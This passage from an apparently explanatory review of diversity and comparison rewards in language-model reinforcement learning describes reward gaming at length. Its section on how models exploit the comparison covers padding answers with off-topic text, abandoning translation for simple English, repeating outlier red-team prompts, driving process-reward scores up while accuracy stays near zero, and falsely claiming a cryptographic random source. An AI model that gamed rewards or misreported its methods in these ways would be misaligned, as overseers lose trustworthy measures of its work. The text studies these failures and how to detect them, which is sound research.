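The second step matters because solutions can run to 25,000 tokens, most of them predictable. The scores of different solutions to one puzzle had a standard deviation of only 0.024 when averaged over all tokens, compared with 0.276 when averaged over the 100 most surprising tokens. The clipping rarely matters, because a z-score among eight solutions can't exceed 2.65.

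The main test was OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 difficult competition problems, with 32 attempts at each:

| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 16.0% | 9.4% | 34.0% |
| After imitating puzzle solutions | 2.7% | 23.0% | 27.0% | 73.1% |
| Then GSPO | 2.8% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 75.4% |
| Then GSPO with the novelty bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% | 28.5% | 76.7% |

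The gain from 29% to 36% is promising but uncertain. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that the plain GSPO model missed, and missed 9 that the plain model solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time. Maniparambil and colleagues also chose the novelty run's checkpoint by its maths results, which could inflate the gain. At that checkpoint, accuracy on the puzzles themselves was lower than with plain GSPO on Bridges (46% vs 79.5%) but higher on Pattern (67% vs 53.5%).

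To explain the gain, Maniparambil and colleagues trained a classifier to label each passage of a solution by its function, such as computing, checking or backtracking. On OlymMATH-Hard, plain GSPO reduced backtracking from 0.41 to 0.08 passages per solution and tentative hypotheses from 2.0 to 0.6. With the bonus, backtracking stayed at 0.41 and tentative hypotheses fell only to 1.2. The researchers conclude that the bonus preserves the model's ability to abandon a failing approach. On the 16 newly solved problems, sequences showing such a recovery were more common in successful attempts (3 of 24) than in failed ones (8 of 488). But 21 of the 24 successes contained no such sequence, so recovery directly explains at most a small part of the gain.

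In a pilot that used less compute, with two kinds of puzzle and shorter solutions, the novelty bonus and an ordinary entropy bonus both reached 28% pass@32. The entropy run peaked at step 5 and then got worse, while the novelty run trained stably through step 20. Two other entropy methods reached 17% and 14%. Maniparambil and colleagues didn't run the entropy bonus at full scale, so the evidence favours the novelty bonus over it for stability but doesn't show a higher peak.

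They freeze the model because novelty measured under the current policy, as in the unlikeliness reward, drifts as the policy changes. They didn't test this by using the current policy instead. Their bonus isn't fully stationary either, because the z-score depends on the other correct solutions.

A frozen measure of novelty can also go out of date. Suppose seven of the policy's eight correct solutions to a puzzle now use a method to which the frozen model assigns low probability, while the eighth uses an older, more predictable method. Each of the seven gets a bonus of +0.04 and the eighth gets −0.2, although the eighth is now the rare one. A diversity reward based on siblings would favour the eighth.

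### How strong the reference should be

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-RL*, varied the strength of a fixed opponent directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on long writing tasks and had a judge compare each of its responses with a stored one, paying 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The table gives scores on WritingBench:

| Stored responses | Score after training |
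|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| From the policy before training | 86.80 |
| From Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| From DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| The best available for each task | 82.51 |

An opponent that is too strong does harm here, since training against the best responses left the model worse than no training. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the policy winning too rarely early in training to learn much.

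They also say that weak opponents stop progress, because the policy soon beats them easily. The table hardly supports this, since the policy's own early responses did almost as well as Qwen-Plus's, and the gap of 0.18 is within the variation between evaluation runs. Saturation might matter more in longer training.

A graded reward should work better than a yes-or-no verdict when the reference is strong. Two responses that score 3 and 4 points below the reference both lose, but PAR gives them rewards of 0.047 and 0.018, so the policy can still learn which is better. The reference's strength doesn't always matter. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a reference policy to collect preferences that help correct a flawed reward function. A randomly initialised reference worked about as well as a sensible one, because the reference only had to cover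 a suitable range of behaviour.

Lei and colleagues' own solution stores responses for each task and sorts them from weakest to strongest. The policy's output is first compared with a response the policy produced before training, then with the next stronger response each time it wins. This method averaged 84.5 across three writing benchmarks, compared with 83.8 for a schedule fixed in advance and 83.4 for no schedule. Because the policy advances after a single win and never moves back, one lucky verdict can leave it compared with a response that is too strong for it.

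### Refreshing the reference

As the policy improves, it eventually beats even the best responses in a stored ladder, and the reward saturates. *Self-play* preference training avoids this by using a recent copy of the policy as the opponent. The copy improves along with the policy, so the win rate stays near 50%. But this makes the reward nonstationary again, and its average no longer measures progress.

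Self-play can also cycle if the judge is inconsistent. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A policy that outputs A learns to switch to C, which beats A, then to B, which beats C, and then back to A. Against a fixed opponent that always outputs B, the policy would settle on A.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) scores steps of a solution by the log ratio of a reward model's probabilities to a reference model's. In a small test, using the policy that had just generated the batch as the reference, instead of the frozen starting model, raised average maths accuracy from 15.2% to 16.7% for one small model and from 3.8% to 4.8% for another.

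Trainers also update the reference model, which anchors the drift penalty. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, depends on such a model. DPO's updates shrink as the policy's preference for the better response grows relative to the reference model's. If that margin, scaled by β, rises from 0 to 5, the factor multiplying the update falls from 0.5 to 0.007. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) therefore updates the reference model between stages to keep the margin moderate. According to Matrenok and colleagues, Meta trained its Llama 3 models with several rounds of DPO and updated the reference model in each.

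The gains from refreshing the anchor compound. With a right-or-wrong reward and a drift penalty, the best policy multiplies the anchor's odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). Suppose that factor is 10 and the starting model is right 1% of the time. With a frozen anchor, training can raise this to 9% at most. If the trainer makes the trained policy the new anchor and trains again, the limit rises to 50% after the second round and 91% after the third. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this on a problem with 102 possible responses, where resetting the anchor every 100 steps let the expected reward keep rising.

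Errors also accumulate, because each round starts from the imperfect result of the last. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proves a guarantee for the final policy in which the term for each round's fitting error grows with the square of the number of rounds, so keeping the same guarantee over twice as many rounds requires fits four times as accurate. Refreshing also gives up the anchor's original purpose of keeping the policy close to a model whose behaviour the trainer already knew. If the reward model overrates a response, the odds of that response compound in the same way as those of a good one.

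## How models exploit the comparison

Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, regardless of why they scored well. If a diversity reward gives higher scores to unusual wording, a policy can raise its score by adding unusual sentences to the answer it would have given anyway.

### New words around the same answer

Li and colleagues also trained a version of DARLING that measures difference by the share of an output's four-word sequences that appear in no other output in its group, instead of using the classifier. Suppose a correct maths solution contains 200 four-word sequences, 60 of them unique in the group. Its reward is 0.30. If the policy adds 100 words of original chat after the answer, about 160 of 300 sequences are unique, and the reward rises to 0.53 although the mathematics is the same.

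The trained model did much the same thing. It often switched to another language or commented on the problem's difficulty. One solution gives its final answer and then adds sections on the hardest part, the lessons learned and how the problem would rate in a competition. Wrong answers received no reward in this experiment, but this correctness gate did not prevent the padding.

The table gives averages over four competition benchmarks for a 4-billion-parameter model:

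| Reward | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| Correctness only (GRPO) | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Correctness × unique four-word sequences | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Correctness × classifier (DARLING) | 26.9% | 61.0% |

The 0.9-point drop in pass@1 may be noise, since it is small and three of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each. Counting word sequences produced almost none of the gain that the classifier did, which is the stronger result.

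The weakness was easier to miss on chat prompts. The word-sequence version won about as many quality comparisons as DARLING, and its outputs were almost as varied in wording (95.6% against 96.0% on the four-word measure). But it gave 3.59 distinct answers per NoveltyBench prompt, while DARLING gave 5.49.

Measures of wording miss differences of content even when no policy is trying to exploit them. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, asked people to write five responses to a prompt that differed in content, then to pick one of the five and rephrase it five times. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one rephrased set consists of five ways of saying "not much". They then measured how well different scores separated the two kinds of set:

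| Score | Story endings | Replies to comments | Completions of a three-word prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct word sequences | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Distance between sentence embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings of diversity | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

The figures are rank correlations, where 1 is the strongest possible association. Human ratings did best, followed by embeddings and then word sequences. In a second test, the sets came from a language model sampled at different temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's token choices are). In that test, word sequences tracked temperature better than human ratings did, which suggests that raising the temperature mostly changes wording.

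Averaging an output's distance from too many others favours outliers, as in novelty search, and a policy can exploit this by repeating one outlier. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write varied prompts for safety-testing another model. Earlier work had rewarded each prompt for its average embedding distance from all the prompts written so far. Suppose there are 1,000 of these, and one has a similarity of 0 to all the rest. A copy of that outlier has an average similarity of only 0.001 to the 1,000 prompts. After 100 copies the average is still only 0.09, so the policy can keep repeating the outlier and earn a high reward.

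Zhao and colleagues compare each prompt with its 16 nearest neighbours instead. The first copy of the outlier then has an average similarity of 0.06, but once the history holds 16 copies, the next one has an average similarity of 1. When they averaged over the whole history again, the average distance between prompts rose from 0.391 to 0.411, while three other measures of diversity fell. The ranges over three runs mostly overlap, but one would expect this pattern from a policy that exploits an average.

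### Difference without a quality check

*Beyond Pass@k* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2026) measures similarity with JPlag, a program for detecting plagiarism in code. JPlag is much harder to exploit by rewording because it ignores comments and variable names and compares the structure of two programs. In one example from the paper, two programs that differ mainly in their variable names have a JPlag similarity of 1.00 but a word overlap of only 0.45.

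In one test, Qwen3-4B was trained on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, with JPlag diversity as the only reward. Diversity rose quickly, and the model's ability to write working programs collapsed. There are far more ways to write a broken program than a working one, so a reward for difference alone favours broken programs, even with a better similarity measure.

The same measure helped when they added it to a reward for passing the tests. They compared it with three alternatives. One was an entropy bonus. Another was based on the *Vendi score*, which estimates from embeddings how many different items a set effectively contains. The third counted shared words:

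| Added to correctness | Pass@1 | Pass@100 | JPlag diversity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.1% | 90.5% | 0.301 | 1.21 |
| Entropy bonus | 74.3% | 87.6% | 0.302 | 1.20 |
| Vendi score | 76.3% | 90.0% | 0.285 | 1.19 |
| Unshared words | 86.5% | 98.4% | 0.457 | 1.52 |
| JPlag diversity | 93.2% | 99.3% | 0.822 | 1.82 |

Rewarding the Vendi score didn't raise the score itself. The word-based reward worked well for code, although a similar reward had led to padding in mathematics. This is probably because Le Bronnec and colleagues extract the code from each response and remove its comments before counting words, so remarks about the problem's difficulty don't increase the reward.

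JPlag's lead over the word-based reward in the table is less certain than it appears, because the JPlag model may have trained for longer. The figures for the alternatives come from shorter experiments, but the JPlag figures are identical to those from the main experiment.

Weak tests may also explain part of the large gain on MBPP. Over five runs, the JPlag reward raised pass@1 from 72.3% to 89.8% on MBPP, but only from 25.2% to 26.5% on the harder TACO problems. Le Bronnec and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete tests can reward programs that don't solve the task. A policy that tries many kinds of program could find more ways to pass such tests. Running the same programs against stricter tests would show whether this happened on MBPP.

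A policy has the strongest incentive to trade quality for difference on hard problems. Hu and colleagues give this as a reason for DIVER's correctness gate. Correct answers to such problems are rare, but almost any output can be unusual, so the diversity bonus is much easier to earn than the reward for correctness.

Prompts for safety testing have no correct answer to check, so a string of random characters can count as novel even though it reveals nothing about how a model treats real users. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) therefore lowers the reward by a classifier's estimate of the probability that a prompt is gibberish. Gibberish here includes random letters, lists of unrelated words and ungrammatical sentences. The penalty was easy to avoid, and most prompts soon became readable.

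Zhao and colleagues replace this penalty with a constraint. A penalty keeps rewarding the policy for reducing the gibberish probability from 5% to 1%, even though both prompts may be perfectly readable. With a constraint, the trainer sets an acceptable gibberish level. The weight on gibberish rises while the policy's average is above that level and falls while it is below, which leaves more room to optimize for novelty. In their ablation, the constraint improved all four measures of diversity, but only slightly. One measure of varied wording rose from 0.811 to 0.834, and the average semantic distance rose from 0.385 to 0.391. Both gains are within the variation between runs. The experiment compares two ways of enforcing readability, so it doesn't show what would happen without either.

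### When one reward drowns out another

Adding a quality check doesn't guarantee that it will influence training. Suppose a trainer scores four translations for accuracy and readability, adds the two scores and applies GRPO's usual normalisation:

| Translation | Accuracy | Readability | Sum | GRPO advantage | Advantage if normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | −1.31 | 0 |
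| B | 0.7 | 3 | 3.7 | +0.53 | +0.89 |
| C | 0.6 | 2 | 2.6 | −0.53 | −0.89 |
| D | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | +1.31 | 0 |

The readability scores are spread ten times as widely as the accuracy scores, so they determine the ranking when the two are added. As a result, GRPO makes D, the least accurate translation, more likely and A, the most accurate, less likely. Dividing the sum by its standard deviation can't fix this, because the imbalance is already in the sum.

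Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove the general rule. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is

σᵢ / σ

where σᵢ is that reward's standard deviation and σ is the standard deviation of the sum. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, σ is √26, or 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The first reward hardly affects the update.

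The balance can also shift during training, even if the trainer never changes the weights. Suppose a diversity bonus has a standard deviation of 0.2. When the policy answers a prompt correctly half the time, correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5. Its correlation with the advantage is 0.93, and the bonus's is 0.37. At a success rate of 99%, the standard deviation of correctness is 0.1. Its correlation with the advantage falls to 0.45, and the bonus's rises to 0.90.

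MO-GRPO, the method Ichihara and colleagues propose, converts each reward to a z-score within the group and adds the z-scores. With K uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with the advantage is 1/√K, or 0.71 for two rewards. In the table above, MO-GRPO gives the highest advantage to B, which comes second on both measures.

They tested it on translation, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The Japanese readability formula penalises difficult Japanese words. English text contains none, so a model trained with GRPO stopped translating and wrote simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability in one example. The same thing happened with Chinese. The win rates in the table below are against the model before training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The last two columns show results with a large readability penalty for any output that isn't Chinese.

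| Llama-3.2-3B, English to Chinese | Not in Chinese | Win rate | Not in Chinese, with penalty | Win rate, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.7% | 50% | 14.7% | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

MO-GRPO largely prevented the exploit without anyone having to notice it first. But once the penalty blocked the exploit, ordinary GRPO scored within 2.5 points of MO-GRPO. The flawed readability measure created the exploit, and the wide spread of its scores made the exploit dominate training.

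Normalising within each group isn't essential either. Ichihara and colleagues also prevented the exploit by estimating each reward's mean and standard deviation once, before training, and using those values throughout. MO-GRPO did only slightly better.

### What the defences leave open

A semantic judge stops a policy from earning a diversity reward by rewording an answer, as long as the judge recognises that the two versions are equivalent. DARLING's maths classifier was right on 89% of 200 held-out pairs. At that rate, it would misjudge about 3 of the 28 pairs in a group of eight. The reference labels also came from a language model, so a classifier that matched them perfectly could still repeat that model's mistakes. Under the labelling instructions, even two solutions that follow the same general approach count as different if they differ in an important intermediate step.

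Some of DARLING's examples suggest how a policy might exploit such a judge. When a user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets, two of four responses name the same shop but give different reasons. When a user asks for a number between 1 and 100, two of four responses pick 53, and three of the four claim that the number came from a cryptographic random number generator, which the model didn't have. Li and colleagues present this variety of explanations as a strength. But if the judge counts a new explanation as a new answer, the policy can earn the reward by inventing explanations.

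A correctness gate stops wrong answers from collecting the bonus. It can't stop a correct answer from collecting it with padding, and it depends entirely on the check behind it. Open-ended prompts have no answer key, so the gate needs a threshold on a quality score. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) sets that threshold separately for each prompt, using the scores of five responses from the frozen starting model:

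threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

If the scores are 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 4 + 0.5 × (10 − 7) = 5.5. Responses above the threshold earn a bonus for their embedding distance from the nearest sibling. The threshold excludes the worst responses to each prompt, but a response that scores 6 still gets the bonus, even though it is below the starting model's average of 7. A separate quality reward still favours better responses.

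The method also subtracts penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and bad formatting, evidently because the gate alone wasn't expected to stop these exploits. Each penalty covers an exploit that someone has already seen, so a new exploit may need a new penalty.

If an output needs a high score from a learned judge to receive a diversity bonus, the policy can exploit the judge as well. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) used GRPO to train policies against process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. With one such model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. With another, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. If either model had been the judge, almost all the bonuses would have gone to wrong answers.

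A trainer who multiplies quality by diversity doesn't have to choose a weight between them. *GARDO* (2025), which trains image generators, gives this as its reason for multiplying the advantage by a diversity term, since a badly chosen weight could let one signal dominate. But one factor can also dominate a product if it varies more in relative terms. For example, if a common answer has a quality of 0.88 and differs from three of the seven other answers, while a slightly worse answer has a quality of 0.80 and differs from all seven, the products are 0.38 and 0.80. The worse answer gets more than twice the reward. Multiplication reliably excludes an output only when its quality is zero or close to it.

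Normalising each reward separately gives unreliable rewards as much influence as reliable ones. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies noise, as in GRPO, so a meaningless difference in one reward can count as much as a real difference in another. Equal influence is also wrong when some goals matter more than others, as Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same method and gives another argument for it. Suppose one of two outputs fails two yes-or-no checks. GRPO gives the pair advantages of −1 and +1 whether the other output passes one check or both. Normalising each check's reward separately gives −2 and +2 when it passes both. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch, which keeps their overall size stable without removing this distinction. On AIME problems, it scored up to 6.3 points higher than GRPO while keeping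 more responses short.

Their claim that it also recovers a signal when every output has the same total is wrong for their own example. If three outputs score 1, 1 and 0 on one check and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, the two sets of z-scores are exact opposites and cancel, which leaves no training signal, as happens whenever two rewards conflict completely. A milder version of this appeared when Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that favours long answers with a reward for staying near a reference length. After training with MO-GRPO, a Qwen model scored 5.51 on the reward model, down from 5.55. They consider staying close to the starting model the right outcome, but leaving the model untrained would have had the same result.

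Giving safety the same weight as other rewards may not be enough. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents to support caregivers, objects that GDPO treats safety as one of five normalised rewards. If one response in a group of ten breaks a safety rule, its safety z-score is −3. A z-score slightly above 0.75 on each of the other four rewards still gives it a positive total, so the update makes the unsafe response more likely.

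Liu and colleagues found that a policy may still optimize an easier reward even when the important reward is given more weight. They had more success using another correctness gate, which granted the easier reward only when the harder one reached a threshold.

### Checks that reveal exploitation

The simplest check is a diversity measure that the reward doesn't use, which should usually rise too if the policy has become more varied. On Code-Contest, a set of competitive programming problems, the 8-billion-parameter model had a JPlag diversity of 0.466 when trained with the JPlag reward and 0.370 when trained on correctness alone. Its Vendi scores were 2.39 and 2.37, respectively. On MBPP both measures rose substantially, so the evidence for a real increase in variety is stronger there.

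It's easy to choose a measure that isn't independent of the reward. NoveltyBench was a fair test of the word-sequence reward, which did not measure meaning. It is a weaker test of DARLING, because Li and colleagues trained DARLING's chat classifier on the same human labels that the benchmark's classifier uses. DARLING's pass@128 in mathematics is better evidence, since it depends only on whether answers are correct.

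Measuring diversity only among correct outputs shows whether the variety comes from failures. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP, JPlag diversity was 0.927 among all programs and 0.921 among correct ones, so almost none of the increase came from broken code. Le Bronnec and colleagues also found that responses stayed about the same length, which makes padding unlikely.

Relative rewards often have a fixed average, so a trainer also needs an absolute measure of quality on prompts left out of training. This should be an answer key or a human rating where possible, or at least a judge that was not used to compute the reward. When Zhao and colleagues rescored their prompts with a second safety classifier, the method that only maximised the first classifier's score did much worse on the second.

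Rephrasing outputs can show how much of a judge's score depends on style. *Reward Under Attack* rephrased a policy's solutions without changing their content. The policy's average reward had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, but rephrasing cut it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain had come from style. The remaining gain didn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, since accuracy had stayed near zero.

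The test for cycling in novelty search also works here. A trainer saves old outputs and scores them against the current reference set. Suppose the outputs averaged 0.6 when they were new. If they still do, the policy can earn the same reward by going back to them, but if they now average 0.1, it can't.

With a pairwise judge, the equivalent test is to include old outputs in the current comparisons. A policy's average win rate against other outputs from the same policy is always 50%, but its win rate against outputs from step 100 can change. If that rate is still 50% at step 1,000, the judge rates the new outputs no better than the old ones. If it is 80%, either the outputs are better or the policy has learned to produce something the judge overrates, and a person has to read some of the winning pairs to find out which.
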